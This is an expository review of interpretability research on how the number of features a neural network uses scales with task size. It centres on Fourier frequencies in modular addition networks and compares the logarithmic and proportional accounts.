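# How the number of features a neural network uses grows with the size of its task

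## What a feature is and what it means for a task to grow

An artificial neural network is a program that learns from examples. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes one number on. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons until the network's answers fit the examples. Nobody decides in advance what each neuron should respond to, so researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work this out afterwards from the numbers inside the trained network. Their basic unit of description is the feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is about dogs". How many features a network uses, and how that number changes as its task gets larger, is still an open question, partly because researchers count different things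 and mean different things by "larger".

### Neurons, width and directions

For a given input, each neuron in a layer produces one number, its activation. The number of neurons in the layer is its width. A layer of width d therefore turns each input into a list of d numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space.

In a layer with only two neurons, the activations are a point on a plane. Text about dogs might move that point along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The strength of the "dogs" feature is then the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching number in the direction. For activations of 1.2 and 1.6, this reading is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2. It depends on both neurons, so neither one represents dogs by itself. A feature for positive sentiment could use the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). Its reading at the same point is zero, and it stays zero if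 the point moves along the dog direction.

Researchers have found directions like these in real networks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes word representations from 2013 in which the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equalled the step from "man" to "woman". It also lists a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers pushed the model's activations along this direction, its output shifted towards the bridge. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the direction affects what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as something that must both predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect on behaviour connected with that concept.

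The word "feature" is still ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists three objects that go by the name (directions, entries in a learned dictionary, and components of a circuit) and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Even if analysts agree that features are directions, their findings depend on which property they look for. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Simple classifiers applied to its activations could tell whether a square held a black or a white stone with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but they could tell whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent with 99 percent accuracy. An analyst who took "black stone here" as a candidate feature would have concluded that the network had no clean direction for the state of the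 board.

### Superposition

A layer of two neurons can represent two features as perpendicular directions, with no overlap. It can represent more if the directions are allowed to overlap. For example, five features could be five arrows from the centre of a circle, spaced 72 degrees apart. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small trained networks do represent extra features this way when each feature is absent from most inputs. They call representing more features than there are dimensions "superposition".

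The drawback is interference, the error that other active features with overlapping directions add to the reading of a feature. If only one feature of the starfish is active, at strength 1, its own reading is 1. The other four readings should be 0, but they are 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two far arms. A network can remove these errors by subtracting a little from every reading and setting negative results to zero, which leaves only the active feature.

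If two features that are not neighbours are active, each reads 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. Any threshold low enough to detect the two active features would therefore also detect the absent one. If all five are active at equal strength, their arrows cancel and the layer is in the same state as when no feature is active.

The arrangement depends on the number of features active in any one input, usually written k, staying small. Wider layers help because a space with many dimensions contains many almost perpendicular directions, so each overlap can be small. But the overlaps add up. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) write the reading of a feature as a sum over all active features, where each contributes its strength times its overlap with the direction used for reading. The sum gets noisier as k rises. Language seems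 to suit this arrangement well, since a sentence about a cheerful dog, for example, involves a tiny share of the subjects a language model has to know about.

How much large language models rely on superposition is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests, and Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, as superposition predicts, but this can also happen when a network has no more features than neurons.

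The usual tool for finding overlapping directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries. Analysts then look at the inputs that activate each entry, called a "latent", and often treat the latent as one feature, although latents and features do not always match one to one.

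### Four ways for a task to grow

In the simplest sense, the size of a task is the number of possible answers. The standard laboratory example is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n, called the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 7 + 8 gives 3. With a modulus of 113, the network must choose among 113 answers, and raising the modulus makes the task larger.

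The size of a language model's task can also mean the size of its vocabulary, the list of words and word fragments from which it picks what comes next. If the vocabulary doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 entries, the model has twice as many items to tell apart. It may not need twice as many features, though, since it can represent "puppy" by combining a feature for dogs with one for youth.

A task can also grow by covering a wider range of inputs. Adding four-digit numbers is a larger task than adding two-digit numbers, though the operation is the same. This kind of growth might require very few new features, because a single direction could in principle represent every whole number, each at a distance equal to its value. Lee and colleagues list a more complicated case, in which three language models represent the numbers used in two-digit addition along a spiral.

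Finally, a task can grow by becoming several tasks. A model that already translates may also have to play chess and write code, even if its vocabulary stays the same. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) uses a simplified version of this, a mixture of 32 artificial tasks that each need exactly one direction. A task's occurrence rate, meaning how often it appears in the training data, falls with the square of its rank, so the most common task appears about a thousand times as often as the rarest.

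A result about one sense of size may not hold for another, and some experiments change several at once. Raising the modulus in modular addition adds answers, widens the input range and adds data. In *Symmetry without a manifold*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) trained networks on half of all possible pairs of numbers, which came to 264 pairs for a modulus of 23 and 6,384 for a modulus of 113. The number of available features rose only from 11 to 56. The larger task therefore had almost five times as many training pairs per available feature, and that difference alone might change how a network behaves.

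### Features, neurons and dimensions

The number of features is easy to confuse with the number of neurons that carry them or the number of dimensions they span. These three numbers can differ widely, as they do in modular addition.

Networks often solve this task by placing the numbers around a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. With a modulus of 15, the numbers 0 to 14 may go around the circle once, twice in larger steps, or more times, and the number of turns is the Fourier frequency. Each frequency counts as one feature, which spans two dimensions because a position on a circle takes two coordinates. There are seven different frequencies, because eight turns in one direction trace the same pattern as seven in the other, nine turns match six, and so on.

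*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes a network trained on this task with 1,024 neurons. Each neuron learned a single frequency, and the neurons were split almost equally among seven frequencies, about 146 to each. The network therefore has 7 features, which span 14 dimensions and occupy 1,024 neurons. All three figures are correct, but any one of them tells readers little unless they know whether it counts features, dimensions or neurons.

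The number of neurons per feature is not fixed either. Kam and colleagues give an exact hand-built solution that uses eight neurons for each frequency, or 184 neurons for the 23 frequencies of modulus 47. Their trained networks exceeded 90 percent accuracy on unseen sums at that modulus with about 31 neurons.

Under superposition, features outnumber both neurons and dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports on a network with 100 features and 50 neurons, where each feature uses 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron contributes to 10 to 12 features. With 50 neurons, the network can have at most 50 dimensions.

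Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. They treat the circle as one two-dimensional feature because it does not split into two independent parts. But the circle has seven values, and a sparse autoencoder would probably use many dictionary entries to cover it. What the network stores about weekdays could therefore defensibly be counted as one feature, two dimensions, seven values or many dictionary entries.

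### Counting features of unequal strength

A network may use one feature heavily and three others faintly. Counting four of them seems generous, and counting one ignores something real. The participation ratio is a common compromise. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the amounts of use that the features get, the ratio is

(a₁ + a₂ + …)² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

For four features with amounts 1, 1, 1, 1, the ratio is 4² / 4 = 4, the ordinary count. For amounts of 7, 1, 1, 1, it is 10² / 52, or about 1.9. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) points out that the ratio never exceeds the number of non-zero amounts and is lower whenever those amounts are unequal.

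The ratio depends on whether it is computed from amplitudes or powers. Kam and colleagues use the power at each frequency, which is the square of its amplitude. If 7, 1, 1, 1 are amplitudes, the powers are 49, 1, 1, 1 and the ratio drops to 1.1. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses a different soft count, the exponential of the entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. This count also gives 4 for four equal shares, but about 2.6 for shares in the proportion 7 to 1 to 1 to 1. Two studies can therefore report different numbers of features for identical networks, and a soft count can rise with task size merely because the shares become more even across the features the network already had.

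### Rates of growth and the four views

Suppose a network uses 10 features on a task of size 100. The table shows how many it would use on larger tasks if the number stayed constant, grew with the logarithm of task size (so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount, here 5), or grew in proportion to task size.

| Task size | Constant | Logarithmic | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
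| 1,000 | 10 | 15 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |

Proportional growth would be easy to detect. Logarithmic growth is much harder to distinguish from a constant number of features, because a hundredfold increase in task size adds only ten features. A researcher who tests a narrow range of sizes could easily mistake one for the other.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue for logarithmic growth, with networks that have several layers or a trainable encoding of their inputs needing only on the order of log n frequencies for a modulus of n. The opposing view is that networks use every feature the task offers, about n/2 in modular addition, because this gives the widest margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one. *Why Larger Models Learn More*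 supports a third account, in which a layer of width N keeps the N most useful features, judged by how common and how strong they are, and drops the rest however large the task becomes. On the geometric view, for which Garg and colleagues supply the mathematics, the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its width, provided that few are active at once, so lack of space need not limit how many it uses.

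The choice between these views matters in practice to anyone who wants to find all of a network's features. The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has to be fixed before training. Bereska and colleagues note that researchers have already extracted millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, but without an estimate of the total, nobody can tell whether that is nearly all of the model's features or a small part. An estimate matters most when the aim is to show that something is absent. Barez and colleagues count verifying the absence of a capability among the jobs for which looking inside the network is most necessary, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. Finding no feature for deception is weak evidence that none exists if the search might have covered only a tenth of the network's features.

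## The view that the number of features grows with the logarithm of task size

Almost all the evidence for logarithmic growth comes from a single task, modular addition. That evidence is narrow, but all the possible features for this task are known, so researchers can count the ones a trained network uses and compare the count with a theorem. A network can get every sum right with a single Fourier frequency, but some wrong answers then score almost as well as the right one. Adding frequencies lowers the wrong answers' scores relative to the right one. To keep every wrong answer's score a fixed fraction below the right answer's, a network needs a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus.

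### Adding numbers as angles

In arithmetic modulo 13, 7 + 9 leaves the remainder 3. When a network places the numbers around a circle and adds the angles of 7 and 9, it gets the angle of 3, whether the numbers go around once (frequency 1) or five times (frequency 5).

The network then has to score all 13 candidate answers. At frequency f, the score of candidate c for the sum a + b with modulus n is

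cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A network with several frequencies adds up their cosines. Recent work such as *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still treats this as the standard account. The table gives the scores for modulus 13 by a candidate's distance from the right answer in either direction.

| Distance from right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Sum |
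|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | −0.75 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 4 | −0.35 | −0.97 | −1.33 |
| 5 | −0.75 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 6 | −0.97 | −0.35 | −1.33 |

With frequency 1 alone, the wrong answers 2 and 4 score 0.89, against 1 for the right answer, 3. Frequency 5 alone gives the same score of 0.89 to 8 and 11, which lie five places from 3. Because the two frequencies have near ties at different answers, adding their scores removes both sets. The best wrong answer then scores 0.69 out of 2, and the margin grows from 11 percent of the top score to 66 percent. Near ties get closer as the modulus rises. At modulus 113, any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998.

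Computing the cosine of a sum from two separate inputs requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but a neuron adds its inputs. The networks of Kam and colleagues produce the needed products by squaring. The square of cos x + cos y contains 2 cos x cos y, which equals cos(x + y) + cos(x − y). Neurons with different starting angles shift the unwanted cos(x − y) term by different amounts, so it cancels when the output layer adds their outputs.

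Most networks instead use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive totals and turn negative ones into zero. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for an odd prime modulus, a population of these neurons with random starting angles also gives the correct answer with probability tending to 1 as the number of neurons grows. The proof allows any nonzero frequencies, even if every neuron has the same one. A single frequency is therefore enough for correct answers, so any argument that networks need more must be about the margin.

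### Five frequencies out of 56

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, showed that trained networks work this way. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30 percent of all pairs for modulus 113. It memorised those pairs early but began to answer the remaining pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

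The network used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variation in its scores. When the researchers deleted these frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they deleted the other 95 percent of frequencies, it improved slightly. If the five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 places away, scores about 2.6, a margin of 48 percent.

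Researchers soon disagreed about how networks combine the two inputs. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) proposed that a network can average the two points instead of adding their angles, and read the answer from where the average falls inside the circle. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then compared both kinds of transformer at modulus 59 and found that their first layers do the same thing. Among neurons that share a frequency, two dimensions captured over 99 percent of the variation, in the disc shape that averaging produces. In a simpler network that receives the two numbers side by side, four dimensions each captured about a quarter of the variation. A single frequency can therefore span two dimensions or four, which is one more reason to count frequencies rather than dimensions.

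### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues use the Chinese Remainder Theorem to explain why five frequencies would be enough and how many a larger modulus would need. The theorem splits a problem about one modulus into problems about its factors. For example, to find a sum modulo 91, one can work modulo 7 and modulo 13. If the remainder is 3 on division by 7, the answer is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the remainder is 10 on division by 13, the answer is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both series is 10. Each series is a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder.

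A neuron can respond to a coset if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, moving six places along the number line makes exactly one turn of the circle, so the neuron responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of six. With the same frequency and modulus 67, which is prime, moving six places makes 66/67 of a turn. A neuron that responds most to 0 then responds almost as much to 6 and 61, a little less to 12 and 55, and so on. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. In the modulus 13 example, frequency 1 narrows the answer to 3 and its neighbours, and frequency 5 narrows it to 3 and the numbers five places away. Only 3 fits both.

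This picture helps show what each frequency contributes, though it is less of a discovery than it may sound. McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer neurons activate only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that every wave-shaped neuron would satisfy the theorem, because their definition of an approximate coset covers the positive part of any wave.

The analogy also does little to explain the logarithm. The paper notes that a number n has at most log₂ n prime factors, but the Chinese Remainder Theorem requires factors that have no common divisor, and numbers have few of those. No modulus below 30,030 splits into more than five such factors, and a prime modulus does not split at all. Networks also don't consistently prefer exact cosets. They did at modulus 66, but at modulus 91 every frequency turned up about equally often over 100,000 training runs, just as at the prime modulus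 89. In the paper, the logarithm comes instead from a theorem about frequencies picked at random.

### The bound

Suppose a network has m frequencies, picked at random and equally weighted, so that the right answer scores m. Let δ be the fraction of m by which every wrong answer must fall short, and ρ the probability that a random pick achieves this. McCracken and colleagues conclude that m frequencies are enough if

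m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

They work through one convenient case. If δ is π/e³, or about 0.156, then π/δ is e³ and the denominator is 3 − 1 = 2. If ρ is 1/2, the second term of the numerator is 2 ln 1 = 0. The condition then simplifies to m > ln n. At modulus 113, ln n is about 4.7, so five of the 56 available frequencies suffice. At modulus 4,013, which is about 35 times as large, ln n is about 8.3, so nine of the 2,006 available frequencies suffice, four more than at modulus 113.

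Nanda and colleagues also found five frequencies, but the agreement depends partly on the choice of δ. With a margin of one half instead of 0.156, the same formula gives 12 frequencies at modulus 113. Requiring 99 percent certainty instead of even odds adds 3.9 frequencies at any modulus. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know which values describe real networks.

Random picks may not be the right model either. The five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues reported have a margin of 48 percent, and the formula predicts that matching this would take about eleven random frequencies. This suggests that training finds better sets than random picking does. McCracken and colleagues found some direct evidence for this at modulus 91, where networks with frequency 2 were less likely to have frequencies 1 and 4 as well. Related frequencies produce near ties in the same places, so a network gains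 less from having both.

The derivation of the bound is heuristic. It replaces 1 − cos θ, the amount by which a wrong answer falls behind at each frequency, with θ²/2. The two are close for small angles, but at half a turn the replacement gives 4.9 where the true value is 2. The error always makes the network look better than it is, because it overstates how far behind wrong answers fall.

The derivation then treats the chosen frequencies, each divided by n, as the coordinates of a random point in an m-dimensional cube. It draws a ball around each point where a wrong answer would come too close, and estimates the chance of failure by adding up the balls' volumes. But frequencies are whole numbers, so the possible points form a grid, and a ball's volume only roughly indicates how many grid points it contains. With five frequencies at modulus 113, most of the balls are narrower than the grid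 spacing.

### A proof without the approximations

A correct version of the argument still gives a logarithm. Suppose the modulus n is prime and a wrong answer is at distance d from the right one. If f and n − f count as the same frequency, multiplying the (n − 1)/2 available frequencies by d modulo n only changes their order. So whatever d is, a random frequency gives this wrong answer a random cosine from the list cos(2π/n), cos(4π/n), and so on up to cos((n − 1)π/n). These cosines add up to −1/2, so their average is slightly below zero.

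The wrong answer comes too close only if m of these cosines have an average of at least 1 − δ. Since each lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sums of bounded random quantities, limits the probability of this to

e^(−m(1 − δ)²/2)

There are (n − 1)/2 distances to check, because two candidates equally far from the right answer get the same score. The probability that at least one of them comes too close cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities (mathematicians call this step a union bound). The random pick therefore succeeds at least half the time if

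m ≥ 2 ln(n − 1) / (1 − δ)²

With δ at 0.156, this gives 14 frequencies for modulus 113 and 24 for modulus 4,013. That is nearly three times as many as the heuristic formula gives, because Hoeffding's inequality must hold for the worst possible spread of values between −1 and 1. The number of frequencies still grows with the logarithm of the modulus. This also works for composite moduli, because the average cosine is never above zero there either.

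This shows that a logarithmic number is enough. A well-chosen set of frequencies might be smaller, but there is a limit to how small. With any two frequencies at modulus 4,013, each number has a pair of angles, one for each frequency. Dividing each circle into 63 equal arcs gives 63 × 63 = 3,969 combinations, which is fewer than the 4,013 numbers, so two numbers must share a combination. At both frequencies, the angles of those two numbers differ by less than 1/63 of a full turn. A wrong answer that is off by the difference between the two numbers therefore scores more than 99.5 percent of the maximum.

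The general result comes from a different part of mathematics. Imagine the numbers 0 to n − 1 as points, and link each one to the points f₁, f₂ and so on steps away in both directions. This is a Cayley graph, and a random walk on it has a "spectral gap", which measures how quickly the walk spreads out. The gap is exactly the margin as a fraction of the top score. Hermon and Olesker-Taylor (2021), in *Geometry of Random Cayley Graphs of Abelian Groups*, proved that with m kinds of link it can never exceed a constant times n^(−2/m), and that random links usually reach this order of magnitude. Turned round, this means that a margin of δ takes at least

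m ≥ 2 ln n / ln(C/δ)

frequencies, where C is a constant. The bound of McCracken and colleagues at even odds is this same expression with C = π/e. Their heuristic steps led to the right form.

An older, related result is the Alon–Roichman theorem, which *Eigenvalues of Cayley graphs* (2018) reviews. It shows that a logarithmic number of random links is enough for every finite group. *Universality and sharp matrix concentration inequalities* (2022) describes the original estimates as essentially optimal for abelian groups, which are those where order does not matter, such as modular addition.

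For equal weights and a fixed relative margin, the logarithm is exactly the right rate of growth, but a network need not have a fixed relative margin. Networks turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them, so the probabilities depend on the absolute gap between scores. At modulus 113, the theorem promises a gap of 0.156 × 4.7, or about 0.74, which makes the right answer only about twice as probable as its nearest rival. The network of Nanda and colleagues had an average error that corresponds to a gap of about 15, so it must have multiplied its cosines by a large factor. A network that can do this can also make up for having few frequencies. Kam and colleagues show that four are enough to bring the error to zero if the weights can grow without limit. A network could also use all n/2 frequencies, which gives the widest margin. The theorem establishes how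 few frequencies can give a decent margin, but only experiments can show whether training stops at that number.

### The scaling experiment

McCracken and colleagues trained both kinds of transformer at moduli from 7 to 4,013, and simpler networks without attention (multilayer perceptrons) at moduli from 3 to 4,999. The moduli included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. In all three kinds of network, a logarithmic curve fitted the number of frequencies very closely. The researchers kept the claim of logarithmic growth in the version they published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

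However, the modulus was not the only thing that changed. The appendix gives the settings for each run, including the weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. These are some of the settings for the transformers:

| Modulus | Width of main layer | Learning rate | Weight decay | Share of pairs trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 100% |
| 113 | 128 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 53% |
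| 977 | 1,024 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 51% |
| 1,977 | 2,048 | 0.000035 | 0.0000075 | 76% |
| 4,013 | 4,096 | 0.00004 | 0.000006 | 23% |

The changes were larger still for the multilayer perceptrons. Their width was always eight times the modulus, so it grew from 24 neurons to about 40,000, while weight decay fell by a factor of 10,000. The appendix also seems to contain a copying error. It lists training sets of 49, 289, 729 and 1,770 pairs for the moduli 64, 128, 256 and 310, the same as for 7, 17, 27 and 59, but a network could hardly learn addition modulo 64 from 49 of its 4,096 pairs.

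Some adjustment is hard to avoid, since settings that suit a modulus of 7 may fail completely at 4,013. But it makes the curve harder to attribute to the modulus alone. Width is the clearest problem, because the largest moduli in the scaling experiment had the widest networks. In a separate experiment at moduli of about 90, McCracken and colleagues varied the number of neurons from 128 to about 8,000 and found fewer frequencies in the wider networks. Width could therefore explain part of the slow growth, and the count might rise faster at a fixed width. The falling weight decay could also affect the count, though it is not obvious in which direction.

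The experiment is still strong evidence against proportional growth in these networks. If growth were proportional, a network with five frequencies at modulus 113 would need almost 180 at modulus 4,013, and the changes in settings would have to offset that increase remarkably closely to produce a logarithmic curve.

The evidence is much less able to distinguish a logarithm from other kinds of slow growth. For example, a count proportional to n^0.23 that matches ln n at n = 7 and n = 4,013 differs from it by at most about one frequency in between. The two curves would diverge over a much larger range, because a power law eventually outgrows any logarithm, but at these sizes a close fit to one is not much evidence against the other.

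### The unexplained switch

The same paper reports a cleaner experiment whose result is harder to explain. In the simplest set-up, a network receives each number as a list of n entries, with a 1 in the position of that number and 0 everywhere else. One layer of neurons processes the two lists and feeds the output. McCracken and colleagues found that such networks use about n/2 frequencies, which is all of them. When they added a second layer of neurons, the count dropped to a handful. It also dropped when they kept one layer but added a trainable embedding, a table that replaces each number with a list of 128 adjustable values, in front of it.

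The comparison was fair this time because every network had 1,024 neurons per layer, the same learning rate and weight decay, and 90 percent of the pairs to train on. The moduli ranged from 59 to 66. Changing the architecture alone changed the growth pattern. This explains why earlier studies of transformers, which all had trainable embeddings, found so few frequencies.

Other papers report both patterns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a network with one layer of 512 ReLU neurons that covers all 11 frequencies at modulus 23, just as the network in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* covers all seven at modulus 15. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds a sparse set of frequencies in a network that has an embedding and receives its input one number at a time. The two patterns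 may not divide so neatly by set-up, though. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the first-layer neurons at modulus 31 have a separate weight for every possible number, as in the simplest set-up, but the networks still rely on a small set of frequencies, and the size of that set depended on the learning rule.

McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why the switch happens. Their theorem cannot explain it, because it applies equally to networks on both sides of the switch. Limited capacity cannot explain it either. An embedding with 128 values per number is large enough to reproduce any first layer that the simplest network could learn at these moduli, since multiplying two tables of weights gives another table of weights. A network with an embedding could therefore use all n/2 frequencies, but it ends up using only a few. The cause must lie in how training proceeds.

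Deeper networks make the puzzle slightly worse, because McCracken and colleagues found slightly fewer frequencies in them, along with lower error and wider margins. They conjecture that later layers repeat the first layer's calculation and so reinforce the right answer, like an error-correcting code. If so, depth can substitute for frequencies, and a count based only on the modulus and the desired margin will be too high for deep networks.

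### Other groups

Modular addition is the simplest example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use approximate cosets. They started from two extremes, modular addition and the shuffling of lists. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) had already identified circuits based on exact cosets for shuffling.

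*Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* is the most useful follow-up for the logarithmic view because it repeats the claim about the count. It covers the rotations and reflections of regular polygons, where the order of two moves affects the result, and reports that both multilayer perceptrons and transformers need only a logarithmic number of representations. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026) studied addition on lists of numbers that all have the same prime modulus. They found a multidimensional version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which supports the mechanism but leaves the rate of growth open. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeat the logarithmic claim for modular addition, but all their experiments use modulus 59, so they are not a second test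 of it.

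## The view that networks use every feature the task offers

A network needs every frequency to reach the widest possible margin, although a logarithmic number gives a decent one. For a prime modulus p, there are K = (p − 1)/2 frequencies, so the feature count of a network that used them all would be proportional to the modulus. The simplest networks that McCracken and colleagues studied behaved this way. Supporters of proportional growth can point to an exact formula for the margin and, since 2026, to proofs about how neurons come to spread over the frequencies.

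### The margin with every frequency

At modulus 13, the available frequencies are 1 to 6. The right answer scores 6, because all six cosines equal 1 there. A wrong answer at distance d scores −1/2. This follows from drawing 13 arrows from the centre of a circle, at angles of 0, d, 2d and so on up to 12d thirteenths of a turn. Because 13 is prime, the arrows point in 13 evenly spaced directions and cancel, so their cosines add up to zero. The arrow at angle 0 contributes 1, so the other twelve cosines add up to −1. Those twelve form six pairs of equal cosines, one pair for each frequency. The score counts one cosine from each pair, so it is half of −1.

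The argument works for any d, so every wrong answer scores exactly −1/2 and no near ties remain. For any odd prime p, the right answer scores K and leads every other answer by K + 1/2 = p/2. At modulus 113, the lead is 56.5.

That figure flatters the full set, since 56 cosines naturally add up to more than five. A fair comparison gives the frequencies adjustable amplitudes β₁ to β_K and limits their total. Kam and colleagues prove that equal amplitudes then give the widest margin. A wrong answer at distance s trails the right one by

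β₁(1 − cos(2πs/p)) + β₂(1 − cos(4πs/p)) + … + β_K(1 − cos(2πKs/p))

Each frequency contributes p times its amplitude to the sum of these gaps over all p − 1 wrong answers, because the 1s add up to p − 1 and the cosines add up to −1. The average gap is therefore p/(p − 1) times the sum of the amplitudes, however that sum is divided among the frequencies. The margin is the smallest gap, so it cannot exceed this average. When all frequencies have equal amplitudes, all the gaps are the same, so the margin equals the average.

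Kam and colleagues cap the sum of the squared amplitudes at B². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the amplitudes themselves then add up to at most B√K, and only equal amplitudes reach that limit. The widest margin is

Bp/√(2(p − 1))

or roughly B√(p/2). With only m frequencies, the amplitudes add up to at most B√m, so the margin cannot go much above that.

Subsets usually fall well short of this limit, by an amount that depends on which frequencies they contain. Kam and colleagues work out the case of the lowest frequencies, which poorly represents the subsets that networks learn. At modulus 113, frequencies 1 to 5 with amplitude 1 give a gap of 0.085, because all five change slowly from one answer to the next. The five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found give a gap of 2.4. Equal amplitudes are also no longer ideal for a subset. By adjusting the amplitudes at modulus 47, Kam and colleagues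 widened the margin by 25 percent for the four lowest frequencies and 28 percent for the ten lowest.

### The choice of cap

The idea that a trained network might use the full set of features is older than this proof. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave a closed-form solution for the weights of a two-layer network with squaring neurons that performs addition modulo p. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, then gave a reason for training to arrive at such a solution. They proved that if the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every maximum-margin solution has one frequency per neuron and uses every frequency somewhere in the network.

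Their theorem measures the margin relative to a norm that *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* calls non-standard. This norm adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, where a neuron's size is the ordinary length of its list of weights. Doubling all the weights of a squaring neuron multiplies its output by eight (four from the square, two from the output weight). Its output therefore scales with the cube of its size, so limiting the sum of the cubes also limits the sum of the amplitudes.

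Ordinary weight decay instead penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Doubling a neuron's weights still multiplies its output by eight but multiplies the penalty by only four, so a few strong neurons can produce the same output as many weak ones with a smaller penalty. The table compares the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found, at equal amplitudes, with the full set at modulus 113. Each row sets a different total to 1, and the last row assumes the same number of squaring neurons for every frequency.

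| Total held fixed | Margin with five frequencies | Margin with all 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of amplitudes | 0.48 | 1.01 |
| Sum of squared amplitudes | 1.08 | 7.55 |
| Sum of squared weights (arbitrary units) | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The full set does better by a factor of seven under the cap used by Kam and colleagues and by a factor of two under the one used by Morwani and colleagues, but it does worse under a cap on squared weights. So the theorems are correct, but they don't establish that a network trained with ordinary weight decay should end up with every frequency. Kam and colleagues cite an analysis by Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) in which a solution with few frequencies has an advantage proportional to p under a simplified form of weight decay, while the full set's advantage in the loss stays bounded.

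A network trained on squared error, by contrast, has to output 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer. Each frequency accounts for an equal share of the variation in these targets. At modulus 113, five of the 56 frequencies can therefore remove only about 9 percent of the error left by a constant guess. The network needs all the other frequencies to remove the rest, so the number it uses has to grow in proportion to the modulus.

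Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) study this kind of training with more general target lists in *Sequential Group Composition*. They prove that two-layer networks with starting weights close to zero learn one frequency at a time, in an order set by how strongly each appears in the list. The proof assumes that newly active neurons keep the same frequency while the error falls. If a few frequencies carried nearly all the variation, a network could stop learning early with little error left.

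### All 11 frequencies at modulus 23

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, from February 2026, gives the most detailed description of a network that uses every feature. The researchers trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 input pairs for addition modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights settled into a single cosine wave, and its output weights settled into another with the same frequency and twice the starting angle. Together, the neurons covered all 11 frequencies at similar strengths, with starting angles spread evenly around the circle.

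The even spread of starting angles cancels most of the unwanted terms that the neurons produce alongside the sum, but two remain. For 7 + 9 modulo 13, the score has its main peak at 3 and two smaller ones at 1 and 5, the remainders of 7 + 7 and 9 + 9. The smaller peaks rise half as far above the background as the main one, so the correct answer still scores highest for every pair, but by a margin of p/4 instead of the ideal p/2.

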